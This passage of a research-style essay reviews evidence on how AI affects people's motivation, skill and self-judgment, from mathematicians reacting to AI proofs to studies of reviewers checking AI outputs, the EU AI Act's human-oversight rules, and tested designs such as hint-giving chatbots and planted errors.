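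More than half of respondents would no longer want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became their main creative task, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article in Chinese. Proof digestion covers everything between checking that a proof is correct and the community deeply understanding it, such as giving talks and writing surveys. These answers are the best evidence on interest. The question assumes that a career exists, so they should mostly reflect interest in the work. But some people may have been thinking about money, since one respondent doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale.

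The result is a little surprising, because DeepTech also reports that the respondents' most common reasons for doing mathematics were deep understanding and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. Digesting proofs would seem to offer plenty of understanding, but many people may get theirs from searching for the proof. One respondent compared an AI's proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which lets you cross safely without ever touching the rock in the valley or learning why the bridge had to be there.

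Self-determination theory fits these comments reasonably well, since it traces interest partly to feeling competent and in control. Mathematicians who explain someone else's proof still use skill, but they make fewer of the decisions. People who mainly want to learn the answer have less to lose. One of them was relaxed about AI taking over the research, saying, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

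### Grief, excitement and calls to adapt

Senior mathematicians' reactions also help to separate worries about purpose from worries about pay, because tenured professors have little reason to fear for their own jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It* (2026) describes grief, confusion and fear in the profession, along with some optimism. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he expects that no one will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

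Students had more practical worries. Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told an audience of about 150 at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that no longer existed. They reacted with anger and frustration.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Scientific American). He argued that mathematicians need to ask why they do mathematics at all before they can decide what people should do in the field. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a worst case in which there is so little reason to keep human experts that their expertise disappears. He considers this unlikely but wants mathematicians to adapt urgently (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

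Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes many mathematicians at the congress as optimistic about their own work. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, felt "more focused, more motivated" when reading about unfamiliar areas, because AI could point him to exactly the results he needed. Before, he might have read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. But these interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result.

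Kevin Buzzard has spent years teaching mathematicians to write proofs that computers can check. In September, he announced on his blog that Anthropic had beaten him to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He still wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field. In a later post, *To grieve, or not to grieve* (Xena, 2026), he sorts his colleagues' reactions into denial, anger, bargaining and depression, the first four stages in a well-known model of grief.

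Buzzard defends the idea that mathematics is about human understanding, which he takes from a 1994 essay by William Thurston. On this view, a new theorem leaves people with work to do, especially if the proof explains little. He cites record-breaking elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study. The new records consist only of equations, without a geometric explanation like the one that accompanied the previous record. Buzzard says experts have long valued the understanding that came with prize-winning results, in reply to cynics who accuse mathematicians of changing their standards now that AI can prove hard theorems.

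Buzzard's stages of grief are less convincing. He places people who refuse to use AI, including the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze, under "denial". But someone can refuse to use AI while accepting that it proves theorems. Buzzard acknowledges that some of the people he describes would deny that they are grieving.

In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), theoretical computer scientist Omer Reingold sympathizes with junior mathematicians but tells senior colleagues to "snap out of it". He objects to tenured professors mourning because he says it delays reforms that young people need. He wants universities and journals to give more credit for clear writing, understanding and new questions. He expects these rules to need repeated revision, because AI may overtake people at these tasks too.

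Unlike Buzzard, Reingold warns against pretending that theorems were never the point. He would love to understand the proofs of certain conjectures, whoever finds them. He hopes reliable AI will let everyone explore ideas that only a few can explore now, even if there are fewer professional mathematicians. This could preserve people's interest in mathematics, but it would do little to help a graduate student who needs a job.

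### Pride and enjoyment after watching AI

An experiment can separate feelings about the work from fear for one's income more cleanly than a survey can. In *Creative destruction* (October 2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 296 amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs each design three small computer games. Participants described each game to a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and could revise it three times. After their first or second game, a randomly chosen group watched an AI design a game on its own. Consumers then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version.

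People earned whatever a consumer would pay for their games. The AI's games did not compete for this money, so people who watched the AI had no reason to expect a smaller bonus.

In the first study, consumers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games. The creative professionals also did worse than the AI. Both groups had expected to win, but changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

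People made better games after watching the AI. A separate group of consumers rated these games 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations higher for fun, creativity and polish, though they would not pay significantly more for them. As in professional Go, seeing a better performance seems to have helped people improve.

People designed better games after watching the AI, but their pride in the games fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.05), and the amount they would pay to show them on a public website fell by 0.13. Their enjoyment of designing fell by 0.10. This could be chance, but the true drop could also be as large as the one in pride. People were as willing as before to pay for the chance to design another game.

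The evidence on pride is fairly weak, because Conlon and Schwardmann tested a dozen outcomes, and one or two could produce evidence this strong by chance. The effect would also be small, and most participants remained proud of their games. But they had spent less than an hour on a task most had never done before, and a mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for ten years has far more pride to lose.

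### Contests and proofs

Go tournaments are still worth holding when AI plays better than everyone in them. The players want to beat each other, spectators want to see who wins, and there can always be another tournament. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving, and distinguishes competitive and recreational mathematics from mathematics wanted for its applications. An engineer who needs a theorem needs only one proof of it and has no reason to care who found it.

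Mathematicians have also built their careers on being first. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician quoted by DeepTech, says that until the end of August, being the first to prove a theorem was still the main standard for hiring and promotion. One survey respondent had already avoided at least two projects because AI might solve the problem after they had spent months on it. Like the illustrators who stopped drawing early, this person may expect less from the extra effort but still find the problem just as interesting.

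The contrast between Go and mathematics has limits. Humans could still play Go against each other when Lee Sedol stopped enjoying it, and people can still enjoy understanding a proof written by an AI. The German Mathematical Society argues that mathematics, unlike chess, is not a closed system that training can exhaust. But even if there are always new questions to ask, they won't give people a role if AI also becomes better at asking them.

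Another difference is that Go players must choose their own moves in a tournament, so they benefit from AI only if they learn from it beforehand. Mathematicians can publish an AI's proof without learning much. One respondent, who had written several papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, considered them good for a CV but was not proud of them. The improvement among Go players is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians will improve too. Another respondent proposed that journals reject a paper unless an author can explain it in a recorded lecture, which would make mathematics more like Go in this respect.

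## What these effects do to people who check AI's work

As AI writes more code, reports and proofs, more people have oversight roles, in which they must check, correct or stop an AI system. Changes in effort, skill and self-judgment affect how well they do this. An insurance clerk who has seen an AI decide a thousand claims correctly may only skim the next one. A clerk who does read it may no longer know the rules well enough to spot a mistake, and one who notices something odd may assume that the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

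### A formula for errors that get through

In a simple model, an error gets past the reviewer unless the reviewer examines the case, spots the error and acts on it:

errors that get through = e × (1 − a × d × r)

Here *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *a* is the chance that the reviewer examines a wrong output, *d* is the chance that they then spot the error, and *r* is the chance that they act on it. Effort mainly affects *a*, and skill mainly affects *d*. Self-judgment affects *r*, because people who doubt themselves are less likely to overrule a machine. It can also affect *a*, because people who overestimate how well they and the AI do together see little reason to check.

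| Invented example | e | a | d | r | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, careful reviewer | 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% | 5.0% |
| Better AI, slacker reviewer | 2% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12% | 1.8% |

In 1,000 insurance claims, the weaker AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches about 50. The better AI makes 20 errors and the reviewer catches two or three. Customers benefit from the better AI because about 18 wrong decisions reach them instead of 50. But all of the improvement comes from the AI, and the insurer now pays a reviewer to catch two or three errors. If the reviewer stayed as careful as before, only about 10 errors would get through.

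This hardly matters if the remaining errors are trivial, but it matters more if some of them are rare and severe. Suppose that both AIs make a ruinous mistake in one claim out of 10,000. The careful reviewer stops half of these mistakes and the less careful one stops 12%. The number that reach customers rises from about 5 to about 9 per 100,000 claims, even though the total number of errors falls by nearly two thirds. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, likewise says that AI tools in general can improve average performance while making some mistakes more likely to get through human review. Unfamiliar errors are a particular risk, because reviewers who know an AI's usual mistakes will probably look for those.

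### Examining the case

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model to explain why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can either accept an AI's recommendation or make an effort to check it, and checking always reveals the right answer. Suppose the recruiter minds the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. They will check only when they think the AI is more than 10% likely to be wrong. They make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everything, or with a perfect AI, because its recommendations are always right. With an AI between these extremes, they accept some recommendations that are probably right but turn out to be wrong.

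Accepting these recommendations is rational for the recruiter, but the employer may want them checked, since it bears most of the cost of a bad hire and does none of the checking.

Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. A random three quarters of the recruiters got recommendations from an AI and knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the remaining 32 counted:

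| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters spent about 10 seconds longer on each application with the weakest AI than with the better ones, but those with the better AIs spent about as long as recruiters without any AI. The experiment therefore shows people taking extra care with an AI they had reason to doubt, not that a good AI made them more careless than they would have been alone. Recruiters in the different groups did not differ significantly in how many times they clicked to open parts of an application.

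Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters made better decisions with the 75% AI than with the 85% one, but the evidence is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a 10-point measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

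Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions described the 85% AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as having performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have responded to these words more than to the percentages. Either way, what an employer tells reviewers about an AI seems to affect how closely they check its work.

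Doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel also differ in how much they trust it. If the AI marks something harmless, the alert draws the doctor's attention to it, but if the AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor will notice it only by searching independently. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such a system. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career doctors mostly searched for themselves and consulted the alerts selectively. Most late-career doctors had stopped using the AI because they found its false alarms distracting and thought it rarely showed them anything they had missed. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief.

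None of the 13 doctors relied on the AI alone. Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors adjust their trust according to their expertise, but they did not measure how many polyps each doctor found, so we can't tell whose level of trust was right. The older doctors may have had good reason to switch the AI off, since the experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no more polyps with AI than without it. Barkun and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary, since they studied only 13 people across three career stages.

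### Spotting the error

How often reviewers spot an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure for a particular year and type of emission, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had invented the AI's mistakes, copying the kinds a real language model had made. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

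| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People could catch the first two types just by comparing the AI's figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. A lack of understanding also led people to reject a correct figure for one table. Only 21% accepted it, because recognizing that it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The study used only ten tables, so a few unusual ones may have affected these percentages, but the differences are large.

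Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. They may have been trying hard already, or the bonus may have been too small and too unlikely to matter. If they lacked the knowledge to recognize an error, however, even a large bonus would not have helped much.

Better AI could therefore lower *d* even if the reviewer doesn't change. If the AI stops miscopying digits but still sometimes misapplies a rule, the remaining errors are the ones people find hardest to catch.

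Attitudes to AI also seem to matter. Among the 1,230 participants who had taken a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, and people who dislike AI may also differ in education or patience. It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, but three cases may be too few to change how much people trust an AI.

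Experts can miss errors that they are able to spot. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked on a new product idea, and graders rated the answers from those with GPT-4 about a third higher than those from consultants without it.

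The other 373 got a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The task was to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence of the answer (1 to 10) |
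|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The researchers assigned the groups at random, so about 84% of the consultants with GPT-4 would presumably have solved the problem without it. Many of those who got it wrong therefore didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Consultants who received the introduction to prompting, a set of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively, seem to have done worse than those who had only GPT-4, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). They also finished faster, so they may have learned to get an answer from the AI more efficiently without learning to doubt it.

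A manager might not have noticed the mistakes either. The people who rated the answers for coherence did not know which brand was correct. They scored wrong answers written with GPT-4 at about 7 out of 10, and correct answers written without it at about 6. A reviewer who judges a report by how well argued it is could therefore prefer a wrong report to a correct one.

However, these consultants were doing a task with AI, and nobody had asked them to check an AI's finished work. The trial also included only one such task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 did badly at it. Newer models might solve it, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often AI misleads consultants today. The result is still good evidence that skilled people can miss an AI's error in their own field.

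### Acting on a doubt, and overruling correct answers

People sometimes accept an AI's answer even when they have reason to question it. Tsipursky describes a 2024 experiment in which participants followed AI advice that conflicted with the information they had and with their own interests.

A small amount of extra work can also discourage corrections. In Beck and colleagues' study, half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than people who could just click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%).

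Reviewers can also overrule an AI too often. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people in the United States to identify the objects in 50 blurred pictures. After giving an answer, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that only a correct final answer could earn them a $5 bonus. At the end, everyone had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won. A random half also knew the caller would tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with other people.

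| Group | Switched when the AI disagreed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Call about the bonus only | 79% | 80.9% |
| Call that also reviewed their use of AI | 72% | 78.2% |

For every ten extra times people in the second group kept their own answer, they lost about six correct answers. They had no money to gain from this, so Almog concludes that they cared what the caller would think of them. Some may have wanted to look as if they had done the work themselves. The experiment changed only what another person would see, so it does not test whether people also overrule an AI to protect their opinion of themselves.

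Concern about appearances could also make people use AI more. Barkun and colleagues suspect that some doctors who doubted the polyp detector kept using it partly because they did not want to seem opposed to progress.

Even the people who expected no review of their AI use would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which would have made them right 85% of the time. The formula for errors that get through leaves out such mistakes, because it covers only outputs that were wrong to begin with. If *w* is the chance that a reviewer overrules a correct output, the full formula is

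final errors = e × (1 − a × d × r) + (1 − e) × w

The second part matters more as AI improves. In the insurance example, the less careful reviewer working with the better AI corrects an error in 0.24% of all claims. If that reviewer also wrongly overrules one in 100 correct decisions, they add an error to 0.98% of all claims. The insurer would then do better without the reviewer, unless the errors the reviewer catches are much more serious than the ones they add.

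Dell'Acqua's recruiters had this problem. Collins points out that those using the 85%-accurate AI made the right decision only about 74% of the time. Even if they caught none of the AI's errors, they must have overruled about one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any. Experienced recruiters seemed more willing to go against the AI's advice, which appeared to help with the 75%-accurate AI and hurt with the near-perfect one, but these differences could be due to chance.

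Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense for the experiment, where the only goal was to predict a test score. In actual hiring, recruiters also have to consider things a test score leaves out. Dell'Acqua also notes that some applicants write their CVs to get past an algorithm. An AI that was right 85% of the time in testing could do worse once applicants learn how it works, and an employer with no reviewers might not find out.

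### Practice for people who no longer do the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that its supervisors need. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machines and take over when something failed. To take over, operators need manual skills and a sense of how the process behaves. They get both by running the plant by hand, which they no longer do. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so operators need more skill than usual. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned before automation, but their successors never get the chance to learn it.

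The Finnish accountants fit this argument well, because after years of relying on software they could not do the work themselves. So do the software engineers who learned a new Python library with AI, who were worse at reading and debugging code, which is much of what a code reviewer does. The Polish doctors' lower detection rate on days without AI may be another example, though the cause is uncertain.

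Checking work may need different skills from doing it. Checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one, and a good editor need not be a good novelist. Most of Beck and colleagues' participants could catch a wrong digit without any experience of preparing emissions reports. Working with AI may also make people better at checking. The senior lawyers in Autor's trial were better at correcting a flawed patent after three months with AI, though they had kept practising throughout.

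The reply is strongest when a reviewer can compare the output with something reliable, such as a table or a set of accounts that must balance. It is weaker when the only way to check an answer is to redo the work. A consultant had to read the interviews and redo the analysis to see that GPT-4 had picked the wrong brand. The reply does not hold if the reviewer must also take over when the AI fails, because that means doing the work.

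Bainbridge's argument and this reply lead to different predictions about people who check AI's work for years without doing any of it themselves. If Bainbridge is right, they should gradually miss more of the errors that require judgment. None of these studies followed such people long enough to test this.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will require human oversight of AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, education and lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Each of the abilities that overseers must have corresponds roughly to a part of the formula:

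| What overseers must be able to do | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems | *a* and *d* |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI (automation bias) | *a* |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | *d* |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | *r* |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | *r* |

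These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, and does not require them to practise the work without AI. An overseer can know about automation bias and still skim the AI's work, and one who has the power to override the AI may be reluctant to do so. Article 14 does not mention the opposite problem of overseers overruling an AI that is right.

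The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If the two reviewers work independently, about 25% of the AI's errors get past them when both are as careful as the first reviewer in the insurance example, and 77% when both are like the less careful one. The true figures would probably be higher, because two people tend to miss the same difficult errors and each may rely on the other to be careful.

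These high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

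Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a manual that warns about automation bias, but it can't measure how many errors reviewers catch or how many correct answers they overrule. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have met several items on such a list, since they knew how accurate their AI was and were free to overrule it. Yet those with the 85% AI made more mistakes than the AI did alone.

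## Tested ways to keep effort, skill and accurate self-judgment

Besides banning AI or leaving its use unrestricted, schools and employers can change how the AI replies, when people consult it, or what other work people do. Researchers have tested many such changes, but mostly in single-session studies.

### Chatbots that ask more of the user

Eleftheriou and colleagues compared a standard chatbot with three alternatives:

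- The explain-back chatbot answers a question, asks users to restate the answer in their own words, and corrects misunderstandings. The researchers call this "future-self explanations".
- The contrast chatbot adds counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, so that users have to work out why one answer is better than another.
- The hint chatbot splits a problem into steps, ignores requests for the answer, and reveals the solution only after the user has made an attempt.

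People who got hints learned the most. On a logic puzzle, they scored about 45% higher than users of the standard chatbot, who averaged 1.4 points out of 4. This was the only statistically clear gain in test scores (p = 0.002). All three alternatives also offered summaries and quizzes, which the standard chatbot lacked, so the hints may not account for the whole gain.

Self-judgment was most accurate with the explain-back chatbot. After studying a concept, its users rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5 and scored 2.36 out of 3 on a test. Users of the standard chatbot rated theirs at 4.65 and scored 1.90. Converted to a 0 to 100 scale, self-ratings exceeded scores by about 4 points with the explain-back chatbot and 28 with the standard one. About two thirds of that improvement came from higher scores and one third from lower self-ratings, so people seem to have judged themselves better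 mainly because they had learned more. However, the difference in scores could be due to chance.

It is unclear whether the explain-back chatbot takes more time or effort to use. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The paper says explain-back users studied the concept faster, but the sign of its test statistic suggests they were slower.

Other designs have had obvious drawbacks. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words by themselves, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o, and with six versions of it that were made harder to use. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and another required users to draft their own answer before seeing the AI's. A third let users read for only 15 seconds at a time, and a fourth only while they held down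 four keys. The fifth replied with a single sentence, and the sixth replied only with questions.

All six versions made people feel more ownership of their text, but also increased their workload and the time they took. The version that only asked questions raised ownership the most, from 2.0 to about 4.3 on a five-point scale. It also raised later recall the most, from 38% to about 78% of the paragraph, but people needed about 6 minutes instead of 3. For such a short text, using no AI worked better than making the chatbot harder to use. People who wrote without AI felt even more ownership (4.7), recalled even more (88%) and finished faster on average than with any of the six versions.

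Some people also got around the obstacles. One reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the AI's earlier replies. The versions that restricted reading drew participants' attention to the interface and away from the argument. One participant described focusing on how to deal with the "sudden loss of info".

### Feedback on people's work and on how they use AI

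An AI can also leave the work to people and comment on it, but the comments help only if people act on them. Fan reports that the revision rate in Alsaiari and colleagues' feedback trial was only 27.5%, even with the most effective mix of reflection and direct advice.

*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) suggests that the steps around AI feedback affect how much students revise. When AI help was optional, students used it for 1% of their drafts. When they got AI feedback automatically, they went on to assess their own work without editing anything 79% of the time. They revised most when the system had them select suggestions to act on. In that case, they selected suggestions for 63% of drafts and edited about 29% of drafts after the feedback. These figures measure students' effort and don't show whether they learned more.

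In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI in August 2026. While practising, most had an AI assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some saw a short text that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Others earned points, which had no cash value, for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

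| Group | Problems with full answer requested | Correct on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback helped, but the evidence is modest. The two groups that got it had 51% higher odds of solving a test question than the two AI groups that did not, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 133% higher. The result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.03). People with feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have only prevented a loss in performance, much like the hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial.

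Points did not raise test scores. They made people use the assistant less overall, while feedback made people less likely to ask for several full answers in a row. Neither made people better at predicting their own scores, so habits can improve without self-judgment becoming more accurate.

Asking people how sure they are may improve their self-judgment. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a system for a large biology course that required students to explain their answers and rate their confidence before GPT-4o gave feedback. Students said they used these habits in their real exams too. This is self-reported, and better habits don't necessarily make confidence more accurate.

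### Trying first and consulting AI afterwards

People who work on a problem before they consult an AI have to form their own view, which they can then compare with the AI's answer. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that working on the problem first helps less when people are short of time.

Their 393 participants played members of a city council and had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle claims over water it had polluted. They read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay to justify their decision. The researchers randomly varied when people could use GPT-4o. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources:

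| Access to AI | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, many of whom said they had too little time left to use it well. With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about a point higher, but none of the differences between the groups was significant. The evidence that the best order depends on the time available is much stronger (p < 0.001).

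Even with 30 minutes, people who got the AI at the end scored no higher than people who never had it. But their essays were less one-sided, with a gap of 3.4 between the number of arguments for and against the offer, compared with 4.4. Some had made up their minds and then asked the chatbot for pros and cons, which gave them arguments they had missed.

People who had AI throughout the task also remembered less of the documents. When given 30 minutes, they could later summarise about 2.0 of the seven, compared with 3.0 for people without AI. Reviewers who need to know a case well therefore have a reason to read it before seeing the AI's decision, if there is time.

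Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a chatbot that required users to make a first attempt. People wrote an essay about the four-day working week with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI would discuss ideas from the start but would not write text until the essay contained a position and an argument for it. Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

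People who had to start the essay themselves took 4.8 minutes longer to write it than people with an ordinary chatbot, but then spent 4.8 minutes less checking the passages. They reported more effort (5.2 versus 4.5 out of 7) but not significantly more frustration. AI text made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group.

People who wrote first did not detect significantly more flaws. Across all groups, people missed about half of the flawed passages. Writing first may have made people faster by familiarizing them with the sources, but the experiment gives little reason to think it makes them better reviewers.

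A delay alone does not ensure that people think. In another group, the AI started writing text after the same delay, however much the person had written. By then, 63% had not written both a position and an argument, and some had written nothing. This group checked passages more slowly than people who had to write first, but found about as many flaws. The comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one because the researchers recruited this group later and a timer fault affected 14 of its 94 members.

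### AI as a coach

An AI can also play the other person in a conversation and then coach the learner, who does all the practice. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans each had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's cancer diagnosis. Between conversations, some got feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totaling about a minute and a half, and some did both.

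| Training | Average gain in standard deviations | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 22% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26% |

The last column uses the Reliable Change Index, which divides a person's change by how much scores typically vary because of measurement error. An improvement counts as reliable if the result is at least 1.96, which is rare when nothing has really changed. Although the average gain from coaching was large, most people's improvement was too small to distinguish from measurement error.

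GPT-4o both coached the participants and scored their conversations on the same six criteria, so people may partly have learned to please the scorer. Human raters generally agreed with GPT-4o when two conversations differed a lot. The paper says a human would prefer the better conversation about two thirds of the time when the difference is as large as the average gain from coaching, but its own statistical model implies about 58%.

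Practice alone gave people little idea of how well they were doing. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown at least quite a bit of understanding, but the AI scorer rated them that highly in only 9% of cases. The session took about 20 minutes, and nobody tested whether the gains lasted.

### Changes to work, tests and pay

Employers can schedule regular work without AI to keep people in practice. The colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on whether this is enough, because doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing many procedures without AI. Detection without AI fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study varied how much work doctors did without AI, so we can't tell from them whether one day a week would be enough.

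Aviation has more experience with this problem. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but evidence from simulators suggests that practising hand-flying alone may not be enough. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. How well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was on. An insurer would similarly want its reviewers to practise hard judgments, because they are probably more likely to lose that skill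 than the ability to fill in forms by hand.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and tell screeners whether they noticed them. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Short periods of retraining with many targets and full feedback helped people when targets became rare again.

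This is direct evidence for the method, but it comes from searching pictures, which differs from checking an argument. The retraining also made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one, so it is likely to increase false alarms. In the formula for errors that get through, planted errors may raise both the share of errors caught and *w*, the chance of overruling a correct output. Feedback should therefore cover correct outputs that reviewers reject as well as errors they miss.

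Regular unaided tests are mainly a way for an employer to find out whether there is a problem. They also give people some practice, but a few hours every three months can't replace much of what they get from daily work. The suggestion by Use.AI's chief executive that employers check whether people can explain their work is also advice.

The evidence that changing how people are paid helps is weak. Dreyfuss and colleagues saw effort drop when pay fell as the machine's output rose. Pay that rose with the machine's output avoided that drop but did not measurably increase effort. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for accuracy did not help people catch more errors.

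### A monitoring plan for one team

Suppose an insurer has 12 people who will check an AI's decisions on claims, and it wants to know whether their skill, attention or self-judgment gets worse. Before the AI arrives, senior staff should prepare two sets of 25 past claims of similar difficulty and agree on the right decisions. Half the team takes one set at the start and the other set later, while the other half does the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for a decline. Later tests need new sets.

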